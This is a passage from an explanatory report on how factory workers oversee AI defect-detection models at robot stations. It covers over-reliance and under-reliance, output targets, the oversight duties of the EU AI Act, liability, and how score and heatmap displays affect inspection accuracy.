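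The employer should also decide in advance when to stop using the model. The invented station normally produces about six false alarms an hour. Twenty in an hour would suggest a dirty lens or a batch of boards unlike those in the model's training data. The team leader could then switch the recommendations off and have the worker inspect unaided, at a slower pace.

Disagreements about whether the arm is safe need a stricter rule. The arm stays stopped until someone has found the cause, and a production manager cannot overrule the person who stopped it.

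### How output targets can defeat the right to override

Suppose accepting a flag takes five seconds and rejecting one takes 90 seconds, because the operator has to choose a reason from a menu and call the team leader. Correctly rejecting all 49 false alarms then takes about 69 minutes longer than accepting them. At the normal rate, that is enough time for 145 boards. An operator with a target of 1,000 boards is formally allowed to override the model but will miss the target by doing so.

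Operators may also have a reason to dismiss correct flags, for example if every scrapped board requires a long form. Accepting and rejecting a flag should take about the same effort, and boards on hold should count towards the target. A safety representative can check this by timing ten decisions of each kind and comparing the results with the time the target allows. The representative can also check whether overrides become rarer on busy days.

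### What experiments show about pace and autonomy

The employer also has to decide whether the worker or the robot sets the pace. Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, tested this with 20 participants who placed coloured tiles on boards together with a small two-armed robot. They always had 90 seconds per board, and the arms always moved at the same speed. The researchers changed only who chose the next tile and how long the robot waited:

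| Condition | Who chose the next tile | Time between the participant's tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the lead | The participant, with the robot following | 6.8 seconds |
| Fast robot in the lead | The robot, working one tile ahead | 7.5 seconds |
| Slow robot in the lead | The robot, waiting for the participant to finish | 8.5 seconds |

Participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire after each condition. They rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration lower when they took the lead than when the fast robot did, and they also placed tiles slightly faster. When the slow robot led, only their ratings for mental demand and time pressure were significantly lower than with the fast robot.

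The ratings of physical demand also changed, even though the physical work stayed much the same, so the five ratings may partly reflect one general impression. Participants gained nothing by hurrying because each board had a fixed time, whereas factory workers may earn a bonus for it.

In *Effects of pace on productivity and physical and mental workloads* (Bouillet, Lemonnier and colleagues, 2025), twenty volunteers from a university, with an average age of 21, assembled small products with a robot that set a pace of three, four or five products in three minutes. Participants completed more steps at the fastest pace than at the middle one, but not significantly more finished products, because they left more of them incomplete. Body sensors showed riskier postures at the fastest pace, although participants did not rate it as more physically demanding than the middle pace. Asking workers whether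 a pace is physically tiring may therefore fail to reveal that it puts them in riskier postures.

People may also misjudge their productivity. In *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 participants worked with a robot at low and high speed. At high speed, they believed they could be more productive but reported a higher workload.

All three experiments used the same light robot, ABB's YuMi, and Bouillet and colleagues' trials lasted only three minutes each, so the experiments cannot show how a full shift beside a heavier arm affects an experienced worker. Still, letting the operator call for the next board is a small change, and van Dijk and colleagues found no loss of speed from a similar one. At the invented station, a small stock of waiting boards would let the operator spend longer on one board and catch up on the next few.

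### What surveys show about work with robots

Surveys cover more workers than short experiments do, and cover them in real jobs. Riso and Adascalitei (2024) analysed EU-OSHA's 2022 survey of about 27,000 workers in *Human–robot interaction*, a report from the EU agency Eurofound. About 3%, or roughly 800 people, used robots that interacted with them. The analysis compared these workers with others, adjusting for age, gender, education, contract, occupation, sector and country.

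Urzí Brancati (2024), in *Digital technologies at work and psychosocial risks*, gives the overall results of the same survey:

| What workers said digital technologies did | All respondents | Difference for workers using interactive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Set the pace of their work | 52% | +11 percentage points |
| Increased surveillance of them | 37% | +8.7 points |
| Reduced their autonomy | 19% | +7 points |
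| Increased their workload | 33% | +5 points |
| Left them working alone | 44% | +5 points |

The difference in pace is the largest in percentage points, but the difference in autonomy is larger relative to the average. Working alone also affects physical safety, because nobody else can press the stop button if a robot arm pins the worker's hand. A lone worker therefore needs a stop button within reach of the free hand.

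These figures do not prove that robots caused the differences. Factories that already work at a fast pace may be more likely to buy robots. The interviewers also asked about digital technologies in general, so a worker who complained of surveillance may have been thinking of a time clock or a phone. And the 3% could include people who work with robots outside factories.

Riso and Adascalitei also present case studies of seven workplaces, based on interviews with 61 people, which suggest that the harm comes from how managers organise the work rather than from the robots. But the employers who took part were eager to share good experiences, and managers may have chosen which workers were interviewed. The case studies are therefore weak evidence that well-managed robots cause no harm, though they give employers good reason to examine targets and staffing as well as the robot arm.

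In a newer survey of more than 28,000 workers, reported in EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), one in four said that digital tools allocated their tasks or shifts. The figure in 2022 was 30%, so there is no sign of an increase, although the wording of the question may have differed between the two surveys.

Urzí Brancati explains that the Framework Directive of 1989 requires European employers to adapt work to the individual, particularly to reduce the effects of monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. A robot that presents a board every 29 seconds, whether or not the worker is ready, imposes such a rate. Employers must also consult workers before introducing new technology.

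### When the AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, mainly for the companies that develop them. These companies must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse what it proposes, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. At a robot station, that button might stop only the model, so its label should make clear whether it also stops the arm.

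Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, including employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who cannot reject a flag without missing a target arguably does not meet this requirement. Organisations must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Before using it at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

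Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk. Its employment entry includes AI intended to allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. What matters is how the employer uses the system:

| Use | Likely position under the employment entry |
|---|---|
| A model flags defective boards | Outside, because it judges boards and not people |
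| Software sends the next board to whichever operator is free | Probably outside, because the choice does not depend on behaviour or traits |
| A model sends difficult boards to the operator with the best record | Inside |
| A model scores operators on their speed and overrides | Inside |
| A spreadsheet counts each operator's overrides | Outside, because a simple count is not AI, though data protection law still applies |

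The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile individuals, such as a model that scores operators. An employer that turns a board-inspection system into a tool for rating staff may also take on the duties of the system's developer, because it has changed the system's purpose.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. That date applies to the systems in Annex III. The separate change to where machinery sits in the Act does not exempt a system that rates workers just because it is part of a robot station. The new duties may not apply to systems in use before the deadline until someone significantly changes their design, so an employer buying one before then should put the same rights in the contract.

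### Who is responsible for a wrong decision

When a defective board reaches a customer, the log usually shows which operator passed it, so the operator is easy to blame. But the log may not show the output target, the poor lighting or the model's known weaknesses.

At the invented station, the model misses one defect a shift, and the operator has to find it among 932 unflagged boards. The students in Cymek and colleagues' experiment missed about a third of the defects that the robot had left unmarked. If operators did the same, about ten defective boards would get past them in 30 shifts, whoever was on duty, so disciplining an operator who missed one would not prevent further misses.

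An investigator can ask whether another trained operator, with the same time and information, would probably have made the same decision. If so, the employer should change the station. Deliberately passing boards without looking should be treated differently, but the investigator should still check whether the target left enough time to look.

Before production starts, the employer should write down what each party is responsible for. Whoever trains the model is responsible for reporting its error rates and known weaknesses honestly. The employer is responsible for pace, staffing, training and the authority to override. Operators are responsible for examining the boards as trained and for reporting doubts.

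Blame can also distort later decisions. If operators get a disciplinary warning for passing a flagged board that turns out to be defective, but never for scrapping a good one, their safest course is to accept every flag.

The person named in the log is not necessarily the one legally responsible for an injury. Under the Framework Directive, workers' own safety duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective model may be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover a factory's scrapped boards or lost production, so the employer has to settle in the purchase contract who pays for those.

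## Why workers follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones

Disciplining operators for missed defects does not prevent them, so employers who want fewer need to know what causes them. Psychologists studied similar mistakes among pilots, ships' officers and plant operators long before factories connected machine-learning models to robot arms, and much of what they found also applies to a worker at a bench.

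### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out terms that researchers still use. Misuse means over-reliance on automation, and disuse means neglecting or underusing it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how people will then perform. The operator tends to get the leftover work, such as looking through 932 unflagged boards for one missed defect.

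*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See explain reliance on automation starting with trust, which ideally matches what the automation can do. People are more likely to rely on a system they trust, but their confidence in their own ability, their workload and the time available also affect whether they do. People can also trust one function of a system and distrust another. In studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A worker may therefore distrust a model's flags and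 still trust it completely when it flags nothing.

### What 68 flags a shift teach a worker

The model classifies 95% of boards correctly, but only 28% of its flags are right because defects are rare at the invented station. Throughout the table, the model catches 95% of defective boards and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and only the number of defects changes.

| Defective boards per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
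|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 | about 50 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

A supplier who tests this model on equal numbers of good and defective boards can truthfully report that 95% of its flags are right. That percentage will be much lower on a line where only one board in 50 is defective. If the factory then improves its soldering and defects fall to one in 200, fewer than one flag in ten will be right, even with the same model.

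People often overlook this effect, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Even physicians have mistaken the 80% for the chance that a positive result is correct. A manager who makes the same mistake may see an operator reject seven flags in ten and conclude that the operator is being stubborn.

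The operator learns the real figure from experience. Over twenty shifts, the operator gets 980 false alarms, and nearly one shift in five begins with five false alarms in a row. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often happen because designers ignored how rare the condition was when they set the alarm's sensitivity.

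The operator is right that most flags are wrong, but a flag still raises the chance that a board is defective from 2% to 28%. Suppose an operator rejects 72% of flags, to match the share of false alarms, but chooses which ones to reject without looking closely. About 14 of the 19 correctly flagged boards would then leave the factory.

The worker learns the opposite from the unflagged boards, because 931 of the 932 are good. Without a model, the worker would find one defect in every 50 boards on average. With it, the worker has to find one in 932. That is rarer than cancer in screening, for which *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites a rate of three to five per 1,000 cases. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Because the model catches the other 19 defects,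 the worker no longer makes most of the finds that would have kept them looking.

Changing the model's sensitivity reduces either false alarms or missed defects but increases the other. With the less sensitive setting from the previous section, 15 of 35 flags (43%) would be right, but the model would miss five defects.

Unbalanced training data can also make it harder for workers to recognise correct flags. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants received advice from two models, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. They were worse at judging when to follow the model trained on unbalanced data. The participants were members of the public and the task was medical, but a defect-detection model trained on too many scratches could cause similar confusion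 if it labelled every smudge a scratch.

### How trust falls after a visible error

A fault lowers trust most at first, and trust recovers only gradually after the repair. Lee and See also report that a system's worst behaviour affects trust more than its average performance does, and that early experience has a lasting effect. If an employer starts production with a half-finished model, workers may therefore still ignore its recommendations after it has improved.

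This is partly because people who stop using a system no longer see it succeed. At the hypothetical station, flags keep appearing whether or not the worker believes them, but a worker who dismisses them without examining the boards never finds out which were right.

A system's reputation also affects how workers respond to it. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the effect. A new operator who hears from the outgoing shift that the model is useless may start dismissing its flags on the first day.

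The pattern of errors can matter as much as their number. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Suppose 40 of the 49 false alarms come from glare on the same connector. A worker who knows this can treat those flags separately, and 19 of the remaining 28 flags, or 68%, are right. But the worker may then mistake a real crack in that connector for glare, so it is better to fix the lighting.

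### Algorithm aversion and self-confidence

People may avoid an algorithm even when its recommendations are accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the term for this, "algorithm aversion", to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In that paper's forecasting experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, possibly because they expected the algorithm to be perfect. Lee and See note that this expectation can lead to disuse once people find out that automation makes mistakes.

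In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. The participants also forecast better as a result. This suggests that people want some control over the outcome but don't need much.

The finding is harder to apply to inspection, because a worker can shift a forecast by a few points but can only accept or reject a flag. The nearest equivalent might be letting the worker move the mark or change its label from "scratch" to "dust". The forecasting experiments cannot show whether this would make workers more willing to accept correct flags. They also give no reason to let workers adjust the arm's speed or any other setting that protects people.

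Self-confidence affects reliance separately from trust. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed as well as they did. An experienced inspector may therefore reject a correct flag that a beginner would accept, and may be too sure of that decision.

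Agreement from one source can strengthen a wrong judgement. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who answered questions in teams, with suggestions from two AI systems. When a team's first answer was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Highly skilled teams were especially prone to this. An inspector who wrongly thinks a board is good could be just as hard to persuade after a colleague glances at it and agrees.

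### Why checking declines after long success

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The habit forms because people check a system less while it performs well, so they notice fewer of its errors and trust it even more.

Other duties make this worse. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people who only monitored it detected almost all of them. The multitask results were the same with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Skill alone is therefore unlikely to protect an operator who inspects boards, refills trays and answers the team leader's questions at the same time. In another experiment, handing a monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

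Checking less can also be a sensible choice. If the worker at the invented station spends 20 seconds on each unflagged board, inspecting all 932 takes more than five hours and finds one defect at most. Some researchers argue that operators who check only occasionally are weighing the time and effort of checking against the chance of a failure. The employer should decide openly whether the check is worth the time. If one missed defect could injure a customer, the worker needs those five hours. If the defect is cosmetic, it may be better to drop the check than to require one that nobody has time to do properly.

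### The circuit-board experiment

The experiment by Cymek and colleagues, introduced in the first section, tested how people check a reliable robot's work. The 42 students first watched a robot arm hold a webcam over trays of circuit boards. They then sat behind a partition, where they could hear the arm but not see it, and searched the board images on a screen for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The experimenters told those working after the robot to find any defects it had missed and remove any incorrect marks.

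Every image was blurred except a small square that followed the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a person uncovered and for how long. The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The five unmarked defects were all in the last block, so the robot appeared to have found 91 of 96 defects, or about 95%.

The two groups seemed to work equally hard. On average, they uncovered between 87% and 92% of the image area. Both sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image to 11. Both said afterwards that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Yet the robot group found about one fewer of the five unmarked defects, 3.3 compared with 4.2.

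Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to a study in which pilots looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If they are right, a supervisor who times inspections or watches where people look could miss the problem. But they did not measure attention directly, and their statistical comparison of the area inspected and the time spent covered only the first three blocks, before the robot missed anything.

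The evidence for the difference in detection is also fairly weak. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the robot had no effect. The value appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only worse results in the robot group. That choice is defensible because they had predicted worse results, but a two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Scores in the robot group also varied more, so a few people who missed most of the defects may account for much of the gap.

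Several features of the experiment limit what it can say about a factory:

- The participants were students in their twenties who earned course credits, and a mistake had no consequences for them.
- They searched images through a small moving window for about 90 minutes, whereas an inspector can pick up a real board and tilt it towards the light.
- About a quarter of the images contained a defect, compared with one board in 50 at the invented station. Misses could be more common where defects are rarer.
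- The robot made no false marks. Workers who see 49 false alarms a shift may trust the model less and search the unflagged boards more carefully, or they may simply be more tired.

People and the robot together caught more defects than people working alone, even though the robot made people worse at finding what it had missed. The experiment therefore does not suggest that people should inspect without help. In the last block, the robot's 19 marks and the 3.3 defects that people found add up to about 22 of 24, or 93%, assuming that people left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment.

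### When two checkers share responsibility

The researchers were testing for social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. It is more likely when nobody can identify each person's contribution, when a partner performs well and when two people do the same work. All three conditions apply to an operator who rechecks boards that a reliable model has already checked, unless the employer records whether the operator or the model found each defect.

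Experiments with human partners suggest that people check less when they can see a reliable partner's result. In a study of chemical quality control that Cymek describes, second inspectors who received the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid the ratings. In another study, of document checking, people searched less after a highly reliable colleague but not after a less reliable one.

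Cymek's two experiments simulated mammogram reading. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, Cymek found no sign of loafing. When they could, they searched for less time than the first inspectors but detected about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone, so a second check can still be useful even if the second inspector puts in less effort.

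A common calculation overstates how many defects a worker and a model will catch together. If the model misses 5% of defects and an unaided worker misses 20%, multiplying the two rates gives 1% that get past both. This assumes that the worker searches just as well after the model has checked, and that the defects the model misses are no harder to spot than others. If the worker instead misses 34% of the defects the model missed, as people in the robot group did, 1.7% get through. Even more get through if the worker also dismisses correct flags.

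### What time pressure does

Workers have limited time and attention. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that people may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, cites earlier research that links greater over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

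A hurried worker tends to choose whatever takes least time, so pressure does not always lead to over-reliance. With a flagged board, the worker may accept a false alarm or dismiss a correct flag, depending on which response the employer has made easier. With an unflagged board, the quickest choice is nearly always to pass it. A target that is too tight can therefore lead workers to follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones in the same shift.

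### Overrides in warehouses and shops

Larger studies of real work come mostly from logistics and retail. In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to researcher Christina Imdahl's slides on the study, about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing time rose by 50%.

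Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers departed from the software's instructions. Sometimes packers had information the software lacked and found a better solution. At other times they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly. Even this second kind of departure may reveal a fault in the plan, because a plan that works in theory may take too long to carry out by hand.

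The researchers then used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the rate of switching to larger boxes for these packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Most of the switching remained, but the result shows that a record of overrides can help improve the recommendations.

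The 5.8% includes departures from both good and bad instructions, so it is not an under-reliance rate. An override rate at an inspection station has the same weakness. The operator at the invented station who correctly rejects 49 of 68 flags has made no mistakes, yet has an override rate of 72% among flagged boards.

Retail studies help show when overrides are justified. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when it had little historical data or conditions were uncertain. Overrides did harm when managers were influenced by pressure from others or poor incentives. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers delayed orders that an algorithm recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. A new circuit board with few training images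 resembles the cases where the retailer's model had little data, and an operator with a scrap target resembles a manager influenced by pressure or poor incentives.

A dispute at Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell justified overrides from unjustified ones. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, relaying a 2026 investigation by Business Insider, reports that warehouse managers objected to software that recommends where to place staff. They complained that it removed people after brief dips in volume and ignored differences in what individual workers could do. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers used loopholes to add staff hours. The managers may have known things about the floor that the software didn't account for, or may have been protecting their own area's output.

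Internal Amazon documents included a proposal for stricter enforcement, on the grounds that the company could not meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy unless people followed its recommendations. Amazon told Business Insider that it was testing the technology at only a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. Staffing does pose this measurement problem, because when a manager rejects a recommendation, nobody can observe what would have happened if the manager had followed it. The problem is easier to solve at an inspection station, where someone else can examine the rejected board.

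None of these studies observed people inspecting parts beside a robot, and counts of factory workers' decisions are still scarce. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* is closer in subject because it compares a dashboard with a conversational AI system for industrial tasks. But it measured how willing participants said they were to rely on each system, not which recommendations they accepted. An employer will learn more from its own records than from applying a percentage from Alibaba or a Berlin laboratory.

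### Which error is commoner, and which is more dangerous

Some evidence suggests that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. In Gor and colleagues' trivia games, teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. But the same players also had to decide when to stop an AI teammate from answering by itself, and in 73% of these decisions they acted later than they should have. Over-reliance was the more common error in that task, so which error is more common can evidently depend on the type of decision, even among the same people.

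Accident and incident records are more likely to capture over-reliance than under-reliance, because following bad advice can cause an incident that someone reports, while ignoring good advice may look like ordinary human error. This weakens the argument that over-reliance is more dangerous, which often rests on accidents such as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on similar records when they found that over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of 1,339 reports in a database of AI incidents over the past decade.

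At an inspection station, neither error is always the more dangerous one:

| Worker's mistake | Type of error | Opportunities per shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a correct flag | Under-reliance | 19 | A defective board ships |
| Accepts a false alarm | Over-reliance | 49 | The factory scraps a good board |
| Passes a defective board that has no flag | Over-reliance | 1 | A defective board ships |
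| Scraps a good board that has no flag | Under-reliance | 931 | The factory scraps a good board |

At this station, under-reliance could easily let through more defects than over-reliance. A worker who rejects 10% of the correct flags ships 1.9 defective boards per shift, while one who misses 34% of the unflagged defects ships 0.34. Over-reliance would let through more if the model were less sensitive or if workers rarely dismissed correct flags. Urging workers to trust the model more, or less, would reduce one error and probably increase the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a more useful aim, that people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

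Over-reliance on a missing flag is more dangerous than rejecting a correct flag in one respect, because the mistake is harder to detect. When a worker rejects a correct flag, the log contains both the flag and the rejection, so someone can recheck the board before it ships. If the model and the worker both miss a defect, the log lists the board as good, and the first sign of the mistake may be a customer complaint. If they both miss a worn gripper, the first sign may be an injury.

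## Designing what the worker sees

A bare flag marks a board as possibly defective without showing where the defect is, so the worker at the invented station has to search the whole board or accept the flag unchecked. A designer can add a score, a reason or a highlighted area, and can choose when each appears. These choices affect how many mistakes workers make, and a display that helps with most boards can make a few boards much harder to judge.

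### A score or a heatmap

The study closest to a real inspection station is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested two displays on workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. The analysis covers 48 workers, who had an average of almost 14 years' work experience. It leaves out six people who ran out of time and two who approved every board.

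The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of two displays. One showed only a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. The other added a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the image that differed from a faultless board. Both displays used the same model. Workers knew that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
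|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejects and the share of good boards that the worker approves. Someone who approved all 200 boards would be right about 172 of them, an ordinary accuracy of 86%, but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50% (the average of 0% and 100%). Because the measure gives both kinds of board equal weight, one missed defect in this experiment lowered the score as much as about six wrongly rejected good boards. The relative harm of the two errors may be quite different in a factory.

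Workers who saw only a score did worse than the model would have done alone. The model's rates imply that it missed defects on two boards and raised false alarms on three. Workers with only a score corrected about four of these five mistakes, but they also overruled about 13 of the 195 right outputs, leaving roughly 13 mistakes. Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all five and overruled fewer than three right outputs. The heatmaps therefore helped mostly by reducing under-reliance, the share of right outputs that workers overruled, from 6.5% to 1.4%. This is probably because a low score doesn't show a worker who sees nothing wrong where to look again.

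The gain of 7.7 percentage points in balanced accuracy is fairly solid, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. The result for wrong outputs is weaker because it rests on five boards, and the groups differ by about half a board per worker. The experiment also had no group without the model, so it cannot show whether workers did worse with the score than they would have done unaided.

About 90% of the model's flags in Zug were correct, compared with 28% at the invented station. Workers who see mostly false alarms may pay less attention to a heatmap.

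### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied what happens when a highlight is wrong. In each of two laboratory experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool searched pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars for a single small fault. Participants first saw a message saying whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. The picture appeared 1.5 seconds later, and they had five seconds to decide.

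In one part of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message reported one. The researchers chose the messages and box positions themselves instead of using a real AI, which let them put some boxes around an intact bar when the fault was somewhere else. The second experiment was harder because it used only fractures, the type of fault people had missed most often in the first.

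| Share of wrong decisions | Experiment 1, without box → with box | Experiment 2, without box → with box |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the fault | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Box on an intact bar, fault elsewhere | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Fault that the AI missed, so no box | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| False alarm, box on an intact bar | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| All trials | 14.3% → 8.7% | 24.3% → 12.5% |

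Overall, the boxes cut errors by more than a third in the first experiment and by about half in the second, though the changes in missed faults and false alarms were too small to rule out chance. When the box was in the wrong place, participants in the second experiment missed more than half of the faults.

Eye tracking helped explain this. In the second experiment, participants looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced and 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials with a misplaced box and 75% of trials without a box. Müller and colleagues connect this to "attentional tunneling", which earlier researchers found in mammography and luggage screening, where people often missed targets outside the marked area. In one older study of tumours in medical images, complete circles helped people find targets inside them more than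 broken circles did, but made targets outside harder to find.

Suppose the model at the invented station marks the wrong place on three of the 19 defective boards it flags. At the error rates from the second experiment, workers would let about six of the 19 ship if they saw no marks, and about two if they did. The three boards with misplaced marks would account for 1.6 of those two. Real workers would probably miss fewer because they have more than five seconds to look. But if the marks go wrong mainly on one type of defect, such as a hairline crack beside a shiny connector, customers could receive many boards with that defect even though the average error rate looks excellent.

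### Why the results differ

Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the model's wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those with a score alone. This model was also wrong about only five images, so the gap is about a third of an image per person, and the paper reports no significance test for it. This is weak evidence that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching wrong outputs, but they clearly did not bring the improvement they seemed to bring for the Siemens workers.

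Much of this difference probably comes from how easy the marks are to check. Anyone who knows the board can see that a component is missing once they look at the right spot, whereas a faint shadow on a lung may be just as ambiguous after a second look. The chocolate experiments support this explanation. Participants could see that the marked bar was intact, so they rejected false alarms about as reliably with a box as without one, and did so faster.

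A misplaced mark is just as easy to check, but checking it doesn't show whether the whole board is good. If the bar inside the box is intact, the other 80 are still unchecked, so the worker has to treat "the mark is wrong" and "the board is good" as separate conclusions.

The accuracy of the marks matters too. In the chocolate experiments, 18% of the boxes on faulty moulds were in the wrong place. The Siemens results do not separate boards with misplaced heatmaps from the rest, so they cannot show how workers responded to the misplaced ones. Even a good model can come with poor marks, because separate software usually produces them. Müller and colleagues point out that different methods can highlight very different areas for the same model.

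Expertise does not seem to explain much of the variation in how much heatmaps help. The radiologists were about as experienced as the factory workers. When Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit-board task to non-experts online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the Siemens workers. Expertise may still matter in other tasks. In a mammography study that Müller and colleagues cite, marks helped weaker readers but made stronger ones worse.

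Highlights are worth having where workers can check them at a glance, provided the employer knows how often they are misplaced. A supplier's detection rate does not measure this. If a model flags 19 of 20 defective boards but marks three in the wrong place, it has correctly located only 16 defects. The employer should ask how many defects the model flags and how many it locates correctly, with separate results for each type of defect.

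### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

A highlight can narrow a worker's search only if the worker sees it before searching. The alternative is to show the plain board first and reveal the recommendation after the worker records a judgement.

Workers who judge each part before seeing the model's result should miss fewer defects, because they cannot relax when the model finds nothing. Senoner and colleagues mention such "cognitive forcing" as a known remedy for over-reliance, though neither they nor Müller and colleagues tested the order of judgement. In Cymek's circuit-board experiment, some students searched alone and others searched after the robot. If judging first eliminated the difference in detection between these groups, the hypothetical station would ship 18 fewer unflagged defects in 100 shifts.

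Having workers judge each board before they see the model's answer also takes time. A 20-second search of every board leaves under nine seconds per board for everything else, including a second look whenever the worker and the model disagree. Some workers will learn to press "good" immediately to see the answer. Others may stick to their first judgement even when the model's flag is correct.

The software has to choose which boards workers judge before seeing the model's output, and it has to choose without regard to that output, either by including every board or by picking some at random. If it showed flags immediately and had workers judge first only on unflagged boards, they would know from the missing flag that the model had found nothing. Judging every board first is worth the time if a missed defect could injure a customer. Otherwise, a random one in ten gives workers regular practice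 at searching unaided without slowing the whole line.

### Scores, reasons and doubt

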